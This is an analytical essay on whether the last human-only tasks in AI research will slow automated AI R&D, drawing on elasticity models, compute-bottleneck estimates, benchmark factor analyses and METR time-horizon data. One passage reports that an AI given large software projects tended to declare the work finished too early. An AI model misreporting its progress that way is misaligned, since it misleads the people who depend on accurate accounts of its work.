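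Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, objects mainly to the pace Jones assumes. The blogger expects automation to come earlier, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the same idea to research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. However, the P-Zero results suggest that AI has begun to make some of those decisions as well as experts do.

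The economy-wide results are at best a loose guide to AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers, unlike nursing, wiring houses or teaching kindergarten. An AI developer can also move its staff to a neglected problem within days, whereas retraining workers across an economy takes years.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa found more direct evidence about σ in Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions (σ = 0), and coding used to take half of researchers' time, as Kwa assumes, then even instant coding could only double their other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase is therefore impossible at σ = 0 if all the code is useful.

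Kwa's model also links σ to how researchers now spend their time. When the two kinds of work are hard to substitute for each other, researchers who get faster at coding move most of their time to everything else. With less time spent coding, they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast.

| σ | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Overall gain per researcher |
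|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.6× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

Kwa thought it reasonable to believe that coding had sped up by less than 23 times and still took more than 17% of researchers' time, which puts σ above 0.5. He was more interested in the last column, which barely depends on σ. He concluded that AI had probably more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, and that 2.5 times was a reasonable central estimate.

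The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, apart from the normal fall in value as code becomes plentiful. It also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way most helps research and that AI speeds up only coding. Kwa acknowledged that people may code more because it has become more fun. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. One suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose, and that about half of the code might have very little value. The real increase would then be about 2.7-fold instead of eightfold. With coding 23 times as fast, this smaller increase would reduce the lower limit on σ from 0.5 to about 0.1, which is close to fixed proportions.

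The code figures are decent evidence against the strictest case, but they don't establish a particular value of σ. They also compare coding with everything else a researcher does. At 98% automation, the σ that matters is the one between the last 2% of tasks and the rest, and those last tasks could be much harder to replace than the average task outside coding.

### Wider capability and higher efficiency

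A ceiling matters only if AI has enough labour to reach it. Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability, or f, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much of that work AI does with a given amount of computing power. An AI that does a task better also counts as more efficient.

The table shows how much research the company gets done when it allocates people and AI as well as possible, compared with people working without AI. The values come from Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.5.

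| AI labour for each human researcher | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 researchers' worth | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10,000 |

Widening AI's capability or raising its efficiency eventually stops helping if the other doesn't improve too. In the first row, wider capability makes no difference, because each person has ten AI researchers and letting AI do more kinds of task only spreads the labour of the same 11 workers more thinly. In the 90% column, higher efficiency helps a great deal at first, but the tasks left to humans limit the total gain.

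A leading developer could already have enough computing power for the lower rows. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the chunks of text that models process) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about half a million tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. If AI could do expert-level work at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers at that rate, give or take a factor of ten. That would use all its capacity for serving customers, but even a small part of that capacity could run more than 1,000 AI researchers for each member of the company's staff. At that point, automating the last few percent of tasks would be worth far more than making AI cheaper to run.

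Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing power. To outpace diminishing returns, every doubling of the total research done so far must more than double both the efficiency of AI and the ceiling that human tasks impose. With his central figures, each doubling multiplies efficiency by about 2.1 and the ceiling by about 11. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, a figure he says is not a probability. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

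His central value for σ is 0.61, taken from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation. But even at σ = 0, with his other central values, the ceiling would rise about 2.5 times with each doubling of research, which is still enough for acceleration to continue. Human tasks don't stop the acceleration in this model because people's share of the work shrinks fast enough, though it never reaches zero. Learning the true value of σ would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether acceleration continues, compared with 45% for learning the rate of efficiency progress.

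The estimate of fast shrinkage is based on METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combined this with the lengths of 96 METR test tasks and calculated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. If that continued, the share left to people would fall from 10% to 1% in about 11 months. It would take a little over two years with the spread of task lengths that gave the slowest automation of those he considered.

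This result would surprise anyone who expects a long tail, but it assumes that only length makes a research task hard. Newman's objection to tidy benchmarks applies here too. A two-hour decision about the direction of a research programme may be harder to automate than a two-week coding job, but under Tadepalli's method, AI would take over the decision first.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a broader model in which research in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for still more research. In this model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce infinite growth within six years.

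Jones and Tonetti use similar economics but forecast much slower automation. They estimate that the share of American business tasks done by people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, halving about every 40 years. With Tadepalli's central figures, the human share of AI research halves about every three months, or every seven months if only software improves. This difference in pace affects their conclusions far more than whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6.

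### Limits that are not tasks

In the comments on Newman's essay, Greenblatt used pure mathematics to distinguish two kinds of bottleneck. He imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast as the originals. He expected progress to speed up more than 1,000 times, even though mathematics also involves many different activities, because the copies could do everything the originals could. If fully automated AI research sped up much less than that, the variety of its tasks wouldn't explain why. The most likely cause would be a shortage of computing power for experiments.

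In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They used estimates of wages, computing costs, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to staff, the companies used much more of it per employee. On a simple reading, this gives a σ of 2.58 between computing power and labour, which would mean that researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

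But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of a leading model required more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated that σ was about zero. In that case, a million extra AI researchers would soon have nothing to test their ideas on. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for leading models by the same factor.

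The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and research computing is assumed to be a third of training computing everywhere, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The answer depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve those methods.

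Greenblatt thought that much better research taste and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. He guessed that the typical employee at an AI company gets about a tenth as much out of it as the best one, and he saw no sign that the gains stop at the level of the best human. Like the experiment-choosing example, this is an argument that skill can make up for scarce computing power, but in both cases nobody has measured how far.

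Kwa took a middle position, where the pace of research depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. If AI makes researchers 2.83 times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes only 1.77 times as fast. That is close to setting β at 0.5 in the threshold model. A company could buy more chips, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a loop in which higher output pays for more computing power and data, though it is slower than a loop that runs on software alone.

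Long training runs also limit the pace of progress. Suppose a new generation of models takes a year to develop, including three months of training. If everything else became instant, a company could produce at most four generations a year. If training or computing power is already the tightest limit, automating the last human tasks will hardly change the pace.

Besides fine-tuning finished models, developers can shorten the wait by training more efficiently. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut a three-month run to about nine days, if the company used it to build an equally capable model sooner rather than a better one in the same three months.

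Some research also has to be done in sequence, so Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats limits on parallel work as a separate cause of delay. If ten experiments take a week each and each depends on the result of the one before, they take at least ten weeks however many AI researchers there are, and faster thinking shortens only the time between experiments.

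## Whether AI abilities rise together

If AI learns the last human research tasks shortly after the rest, those tasks won't slow research for long. Greenblatt expects this because he thinks most research tasks draw on the same basic abilities. If so, a model that is better than others at one kind of work should usually be better at other kinds too. Most researchers who have looked for this pattern in benchmark scores have found a strong general capability factor, a single underlying quantity that statistically accounts for much of the difference between AI models across many tests. The factor is good evidence that measured abilities rise together, but much weaker evidence about how far apart in time AI will learn the last research tasks.

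### How a factor emerges from test scores

The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain it. The example below uses the scores of five invented AI models to show how the calculation works.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
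| A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 40 | 37 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 70 | 67 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 60 | 63 |

Every test has an average score of 50. To measure how closely maths and coding scores go together, we can multiply each model's distance from 50 in maths by its distance from 50 in coding. Model A is 20 below average in maths and 10 below in coding, so its product is 200. The five models' products add up to 800. They would have added up to 1,000 if the two columns had been identical, so the correlation is 0.8. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Science has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the other subjects.

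Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, a measure of how widely the models are spread out. The best weights here are almost equal, so the first component is close to the average in the last column. It accounts for 91% of the variance. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, is the maths score minus the coding score in this table. It accounts for 7% and separates B and E, which are better at maths, from A and D, which are better at coding. A third component accounts for the remaining 2%.

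Factor analysis starts from a theory of where scores come from. In its simplest form,

score = loading × hidden ability + error

The loading is how strongly a test depends on the ability, and the error covers everything specific to that test. Principal component analysis breaks down all the variance, including the noise, while factor analysis models only the variance that the tests share.

Neither method shows why the scores correlate. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a real capacity that causes the scores. Psychologists have argued since 1916 that tests might correlate only because each one draws on many small skills, some of which other tests also use.

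### What the studies found

The largest recent analysis, Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), covers the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tests. One factor accounted for 72% of the tests' shared variance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. Krakauer gathered results for 39 models, 19 of which had complete scores on five main tests, and put the figure at 90%. In studies of people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60%.

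Kearns reviews earlier work that found something similar. Burnell and colleagues (2023) preferred three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried the categories psychologists use for human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the data didn't fit them. They instead found one factor on which every test loaded heavily and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

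Ruan and colleagues (2024) used this idea to develop what they called observational scaling laws. They reduced seven benchmark scores to three components, then used these to fit a curve predicting models' performance on more complicated tasks. The curve was fitted only to weaker models, but it predicted the results of stronger ones better than curves based on model size or training computation. Scores on simple tests can therefore help predict when models will manage a harder one.

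| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 33% of shared variance |

These percentages are not directly comparable, partly because using fewer tests inflates them. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance with five tests and 53% with 19. Even with five unrelated tests, it would account for 20%. The finding of one large factor is solid, but the difference between 75% and 90% means little.

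A single factor also usually leaves some of the correlation between tests unexplained. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single factor too, but some tests with similar content, including two with mathematical questions, remained correlated after accounting for it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

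score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The curve is fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations, since hardly anyone runs new models on old tests. The method makes up for the missing scores by linking tests through models that were run on both. If a model scores 95% on an old test and 20% on a new one, the new one must be harder, and this comparison puts both tests, and every model run on either, on the same scale.

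A single capability number per model explains benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' curve relating capability to score accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. Capability also accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale.

Epoch AI scales its published capabilities index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. By November 2026 the record was 174, which Claude Fable 5.2 had just reached (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) revises the index to give better-justified ranges of uncertainty. METR used a capability index in its assessment of Anthropic.

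### Why the last tasks could still be years apart

A general factor reflects how models rank against one another. It doesn't show how hard the tasks are.

Suppose someone adds a test of open-ended research to the invented table, and the five models score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 out of 100. These scores have a correlation of 1 with the science scores, and adding them even raises the first component's share of the variance from 91% to 93%. Yet the best model scores 70 in science and only 5 in research. The calculation doesn't reflect this gap because correlation doesn't depend on a test's average score.

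School subjects work the same way. Among pupils aged 6 to 18, those best at arithmetic are also the most likely to know calculus, but pupils learn arithmetic many years before calculus.

So even if one factor explained every difference between models, AI could learn the last research tasks years apart. Suppose a research job consists of 100 tasks that all depend on the same capability, and the last task needs 100 times as much effective compute as the 99th. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI learns the last task two years after the 99th. In general,

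delay in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth)

| Effective compute for the last task, relative to the 99th | Growth of 4× a year | 10× a year | 30× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 10 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 100 times | 3.3 years | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 10,000 times | 6.6 years | 4 years | 2.7 years |

A perfect general factor is compatible with every cell of this table. The growth rate is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about six a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would take 2.6 years to cross without larger training runs. But their estimates range from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year, so crossing the gap this way could take 14 months or never happen.

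Their formula gives each model a single capability but each benchmark its own difficulty. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, so if one benchmark were 1.1 units harder than another, they would solve it about two years later. Progress may have roughly doubled in speed in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, which would shorten that delay from 3.1 years to 1.6.

The last few percent of a single benchmark can also take a long time. On a test with a slope of 2, raising the score from 50% to 90% takes 1.1 units of capability, or two years at 0.55 units a year. Going from 90% to 99% takes another 2.2 years.

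Abilities also arrive in sequence in real scores. In the version of the analysis that Kearns prefers, three main abilities are correlated and all increase with model size, but each begins to rise at a larger size than the one before. Counting objects and reading simple formulas come early. Spotting sarcasm and judging causes come later, and keeping track of a situation over several steps appears mostly in the largest models.

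*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines more directly how tasks are spaced in difficulty, using 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, length barely affects how hard they are for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Tasks can evidently bunch together in difficulty, as people who expect a quick finish believe. But the bunching here is among short tasks, while Lifland expects it among tasks that would take a person many years, far longer than any in the data.

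Unrelated abilities could also reach the human level in the same month if developers worked hard on all of them. A general factor is neither necessary nor sufficient for the last tasks to be automated all at once.

If the last task depends on the same capability as the others, every improvement on those tasks also brings the last one closer to automation, even if nobody works on it directly. The last task is then less likely to remain unautomated for decades. The date of its automation is also easier to forecast, provided someone can estimate the level of capability the task requires.

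Thresholds are hardest to estimate for the tasks that matter most here. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet and the bottom of an S-curve gives little indication of where the steep part begins. The scale is also partly a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. Units can be converted into years for past progress, since the best models' scores have risen roughly linearly over time, but nobody knows whether a unit will take as long at levels no model has reached.

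### How much comes from size and date

Newer models are usually larger and better at nearly everything, so almost any test would rank Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Scores on different tests might therefore correlate simply because the samples mix old and new models, much as shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks, and warned that a wide range of release dates raises such figures.

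Krakauer allowed for this by subtracting the average improvement over time from each score, which reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Most of the factor therefore remains, and a model that scores well for its date in one subject tends to do so in others.

Krakauer also divided the models by period. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. He sees the drop as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, but acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. One unusual model could account for the change. When he instead added models to a single growing sample, the share stayed above 90%.

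Another of his results is only weak evidence that models trade one ability for another. After he removed the general factor from the five main tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. When the first component is close to a plain average, removing it is enough to produce an average of about −0.25, because each model's five remainders then add up to roughly zero, so positive remainders on some tests mean negative ones on others.

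Kearns similarly argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it). Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. When the analysis included size and used S-shaped curves instead of straight lines, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. However, a version with the curves but without size gave almost the same split, so the curves seem to have caused it.

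This objection weakens the case for a quick finish less than it first appears to. Developers will keep increasing effective compute, and if that improves every ability, abilities will rise together whether the common factor is intelligence or just size. The case depends more on whether scale also improves abilities that nobody has trained for.

### A shared ability, or work on everything at once

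Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs unrelated tasks, so improving it makes models better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want them. The difference matters for the last research tasks because models would get better at a neglected task anyway in the deep world, but in the contingent world they would do so only after someone collected the right data.

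The essay's evidence is a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark listed. The second component was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

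Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The essay treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It finds stronger evidence in developers' spending on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if ability in one field carried over freely to others. But developers might buy such data even if it also improved models in general.

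A similar difference appeared in 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index, then a record, but 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The gaps are small compared with the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra on the general index, so general progress still outweighs specialisation.

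Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that its method scales each subject's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. These scores therefore can't show whether mathematics and software improve at the same rate. Their lines on a chart would climb together even if one subject were advancing twice as fast as the other.

### The tasks missing from the data

The general factor comes from the kind of tidy benchmarks that Newman distrusted. Scores in the index must fall between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out tests that only rank models against each other. It also looks for variety, economic value and wide use when choosing tests. However, correlations among these tests can't show whether open-ended research would follow the same pattern.

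A more basic problem is that factor analysis only works on tasks that some models can do and others can't. If every model fails a task, or every model passes it, the scores are all the same, so they have no variance and can't correlate with anything, and the task has to be dropped. The last few percent of tasks, which still need people, are often ones that every model fails. Those tasks enter the data only once AI has begun to learn them.

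*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its earlier set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

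Designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, so this result is more relevant than another high score in mathematics. But such a gap is compatible with a general factor, and a single round of tests, like the one by Kirgis and colleagues, can't show how long the gap will last. A useful evaluation also has to meet a high standard, and models may have come much closer to meeting it in 2026 while still producing no useful designs.

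### Data on research tasks themselves

A better test would start from a list of research tasks, such as Epoch AI's inventory, and include the ones that seem hardest for AI. Several generations of models from different developers would attempt every task with the same budget and tools. Researchers would mark the results without knowing which came from AI and which from experienced staff. They would use a graded scale instead of pass or fail, to show progress before any model succeeded. At least some tasks would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

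The results could then answer two questions. The first is whether a model's general score predicts its scores on research tasks, among models released within a few months of each other. If it does, research draws on the same capability as other work, and the scores don't rise together only because both improve over time. The second is when AI matches people at each task. The spread of those dates, with tasks weighted by the hours they took before AI, would show how far the last tasks lag behind the rest. Even if the general score predicted the research scores almost perfectly, the dates could be ten years apart.

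Suppose three successive models earn 10%, 20% and 35% of the available marks for choosing a research direction. These are roughly equal steps along an S-curve, and at that rate the fourth model after them should pass 90%. If a new model comes out every four months, that is 16 months away. If all three models had earned no marks, we couldn't estimate a date, even if each model had come closer to earning some.

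Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a small trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch AI concluded that AI couldn't yet automate the organisation's jobs. Eleven tasks are too few to identify the last few percent of the work, since each is 9% of the list. A trial with 60 tasks and 12 models, each attempting every task three times, would produce 2,160 pieces of work. Marking them at two hours each would take one researcher about two years.

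## Whether uneven ability profiles persist

An AI system has an uneven profile if it is far better than people at some tasks and worse than them at others. Today's systems have uneven profiles, even though their scores on different tests are strongly correlated. Whether the last research tasks are automated slowly or all at once depends on how long each weak spot lasts.

The phrase "jagged frontier", a common name for this pattern, comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. Half of the group did 18 tasks of the kind involved in launching a new product. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better answers. The other half analysed a business case that the researchers had picked because they expected GPT-4 to get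 it wrong, as the solution depended on combining a spreadsheet with details from interview notes. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

Researchers now have enough data to track gaps in frontier AI's abilities over time. They can compare its success across tasks that take people equally long, at different levels of reliability, and on work that is easy or hard to check. These gaps haven't all moved in the same direction.

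### Tasks that take people equally long

METR tests each model six times on each task and estimates the length of most tasks from how long skilled people take to do them. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. So how hard a task is for AI depends a lot on things other than how long it takes a person.

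Repeated failure on the same tasks limits what a company can gain by having AI try again. Even with an automatic test to pick out the successful attempts, ten attempts by GPT-5 would solve not much more than two thirds of the tasks. They would solve 99.9% if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

The spread is much wider between different kinds of work. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Operating a computer by looking at the screen was one of the weakest areas, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). A model that could handle five hours of programming might manage only three minutes of clicking through web pages.

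However, both horizons had been doubling about twice a year, so a gap of 40 to 100 times amounted to a delay of about three years. AI's ability to use a computer was improving as fast as its ability to program, so the relative gap was neither closing nor widening.

### How much reliability costs

A model's 80% horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons shows how quickly a model becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, lists METR's results for the first two models below. The third row has METR's initial estimates from February 2026.

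| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |

The ratio seems to have more than doubled, but the last figure is uncertain. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Opus 4.6's corrected 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that interval, the ratio would be about five, similar to o3's. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar. There is weak evidence that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened, and hardly any that it has narrowed.

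If the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon stays the same, models should reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length a fixed time after earlier models reached 50%. A ratio of 5.5 is about 2.5 doublings, so with horizons doubling every four months, the delay should be about ten months. The actual delay has been at least that long. In April 2025, o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes, and ten months later Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only 63 minutes.

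METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, which is eight doublings below its 50% horizon. Those doublings correspond to a delay of 2.7 years, but this estimate is little more than a guess because it relies on the far end of the curve.

Reliability matters most where nothing catches mistakes. If a research project has ten steps and AI gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole project goes right 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it goes right 90% of the time, but until AI is that reliable, someone has to check the steps.

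### Large projects that AI can test for itself

AI has improved fastest on software projects whose results it can easily check. In a 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such projects when they needed few new ideas. He had expected this horizon to be four times as long as the one on METR's tasks, but he estimated that it was about 20 times as long and thought it could be well over 100 times as long.

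AI does so well here because it can write its own tests and keep improving the program until it passes them. A bad decision does little harm if the next round of tests reveals it. The same tests also make it easier for developers to train models on this kind of work.

Greenblatt gave an AI two projects that he thought would each take people three to 30 years of work. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the AI completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. The code was poor, and the AI tended to declare the work finished too early.

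He also gave a similar setup an AI research task that was easy to check but involved improving something already well optimised. The setup made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, so it mostly made small adjustments. A clear score was evidently not enough for further progress once small adjustments stopped helping.

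Greenblatt thinks only a small part of the research done at AI companies is both easy to check and possible without new ideas. That part includes writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, building simple internal tools, and trying out different prompts against a benchmark that takes little compute. It excludes optimising a full-scale training run, because checking whether a change worked requires a compute-heavy experiment. He expected progress on the easily checked tasks to speed up research moderately before other work became the limit.

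He also compared tasks that AI can check for itself with tasks that developers can grade but the AI can't easily check while it works, and with tasks that even developers struggle to grade. He thought most of the drop in performance came as soon as AI lost the ability to check itself. If he is right, Newman's worry about tasks without verifiable rewards covers only part of the problem. Even if a developer found a way to grade research decisions in training, the AI might still be unable to tell, halfway through a project, that it had made a bad one.

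An extreme strength might still make up for a weakness by making research depend less on the tasks that AI does badly. Greenblatt imagined an AI that did easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but was otherwise no better than existing models. He thought it would greatly accelerate research anyway, perhaps by finding huge improvements through tiny experiments.

### METR's November 2026 update

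In its update, METR tried to measure the part of the frontier that its earlier tests had missed. Newsroom America describes the main question as how far progress on automatically checked tasks carries over to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. METR's staff found none of the models' work useful in the exercise on designing evaluations, but there was no earlier round for comparison, so the exercise can't show whether the gap between these two kinds of work has narrowed. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

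Kinniment and colleagues also warned that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Most of METR's older tasks had become too easy for the best models, and by May METR considered any horizon measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Long tasks are expensive to create, and METR often has to estimate how long they would take a person.

An outside reanalysis suggests that delays measured in doublings are more reliable than any particular time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the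 analysis.

One possible exception is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and AI's progress would look slower than it was.

### The frontier inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI borrowed the phrase "jagged frontier" to describe how coding agents perform in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

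Most theories of the last few percent would predict a different order. Coding is supposed to be AI's strongest skill, and monitoring a training run seems to require experience. One possible explanation is that a failing run shows familiar symptoms, while inference software has to coordinate many chips at once. Greenblatt counts such systems among the hardest to build through a series of small improvements. The two kinds of task may also differ in length, so the figures don't prove that inference code is harder for AI than its difficulty for humans would suggest. But they do make it risky to guess from job names which tasks will be automated last.

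Similarly, Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research-debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The length of the tasks alone can't explain the failures, because by September OpenAI had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A research bug is often poorly defined. The code may run without errors and produce a believable but wrong result, so the AI has to suspect a problem before it can test anything. A wrong fix can also make the symptom disappear. That would put much of this work outside the tasks that AI can solve by retrying until a test passes. However, an AI that fails some tasks may still solve most of them, so the result shows that this weakness exists but not how large it is.

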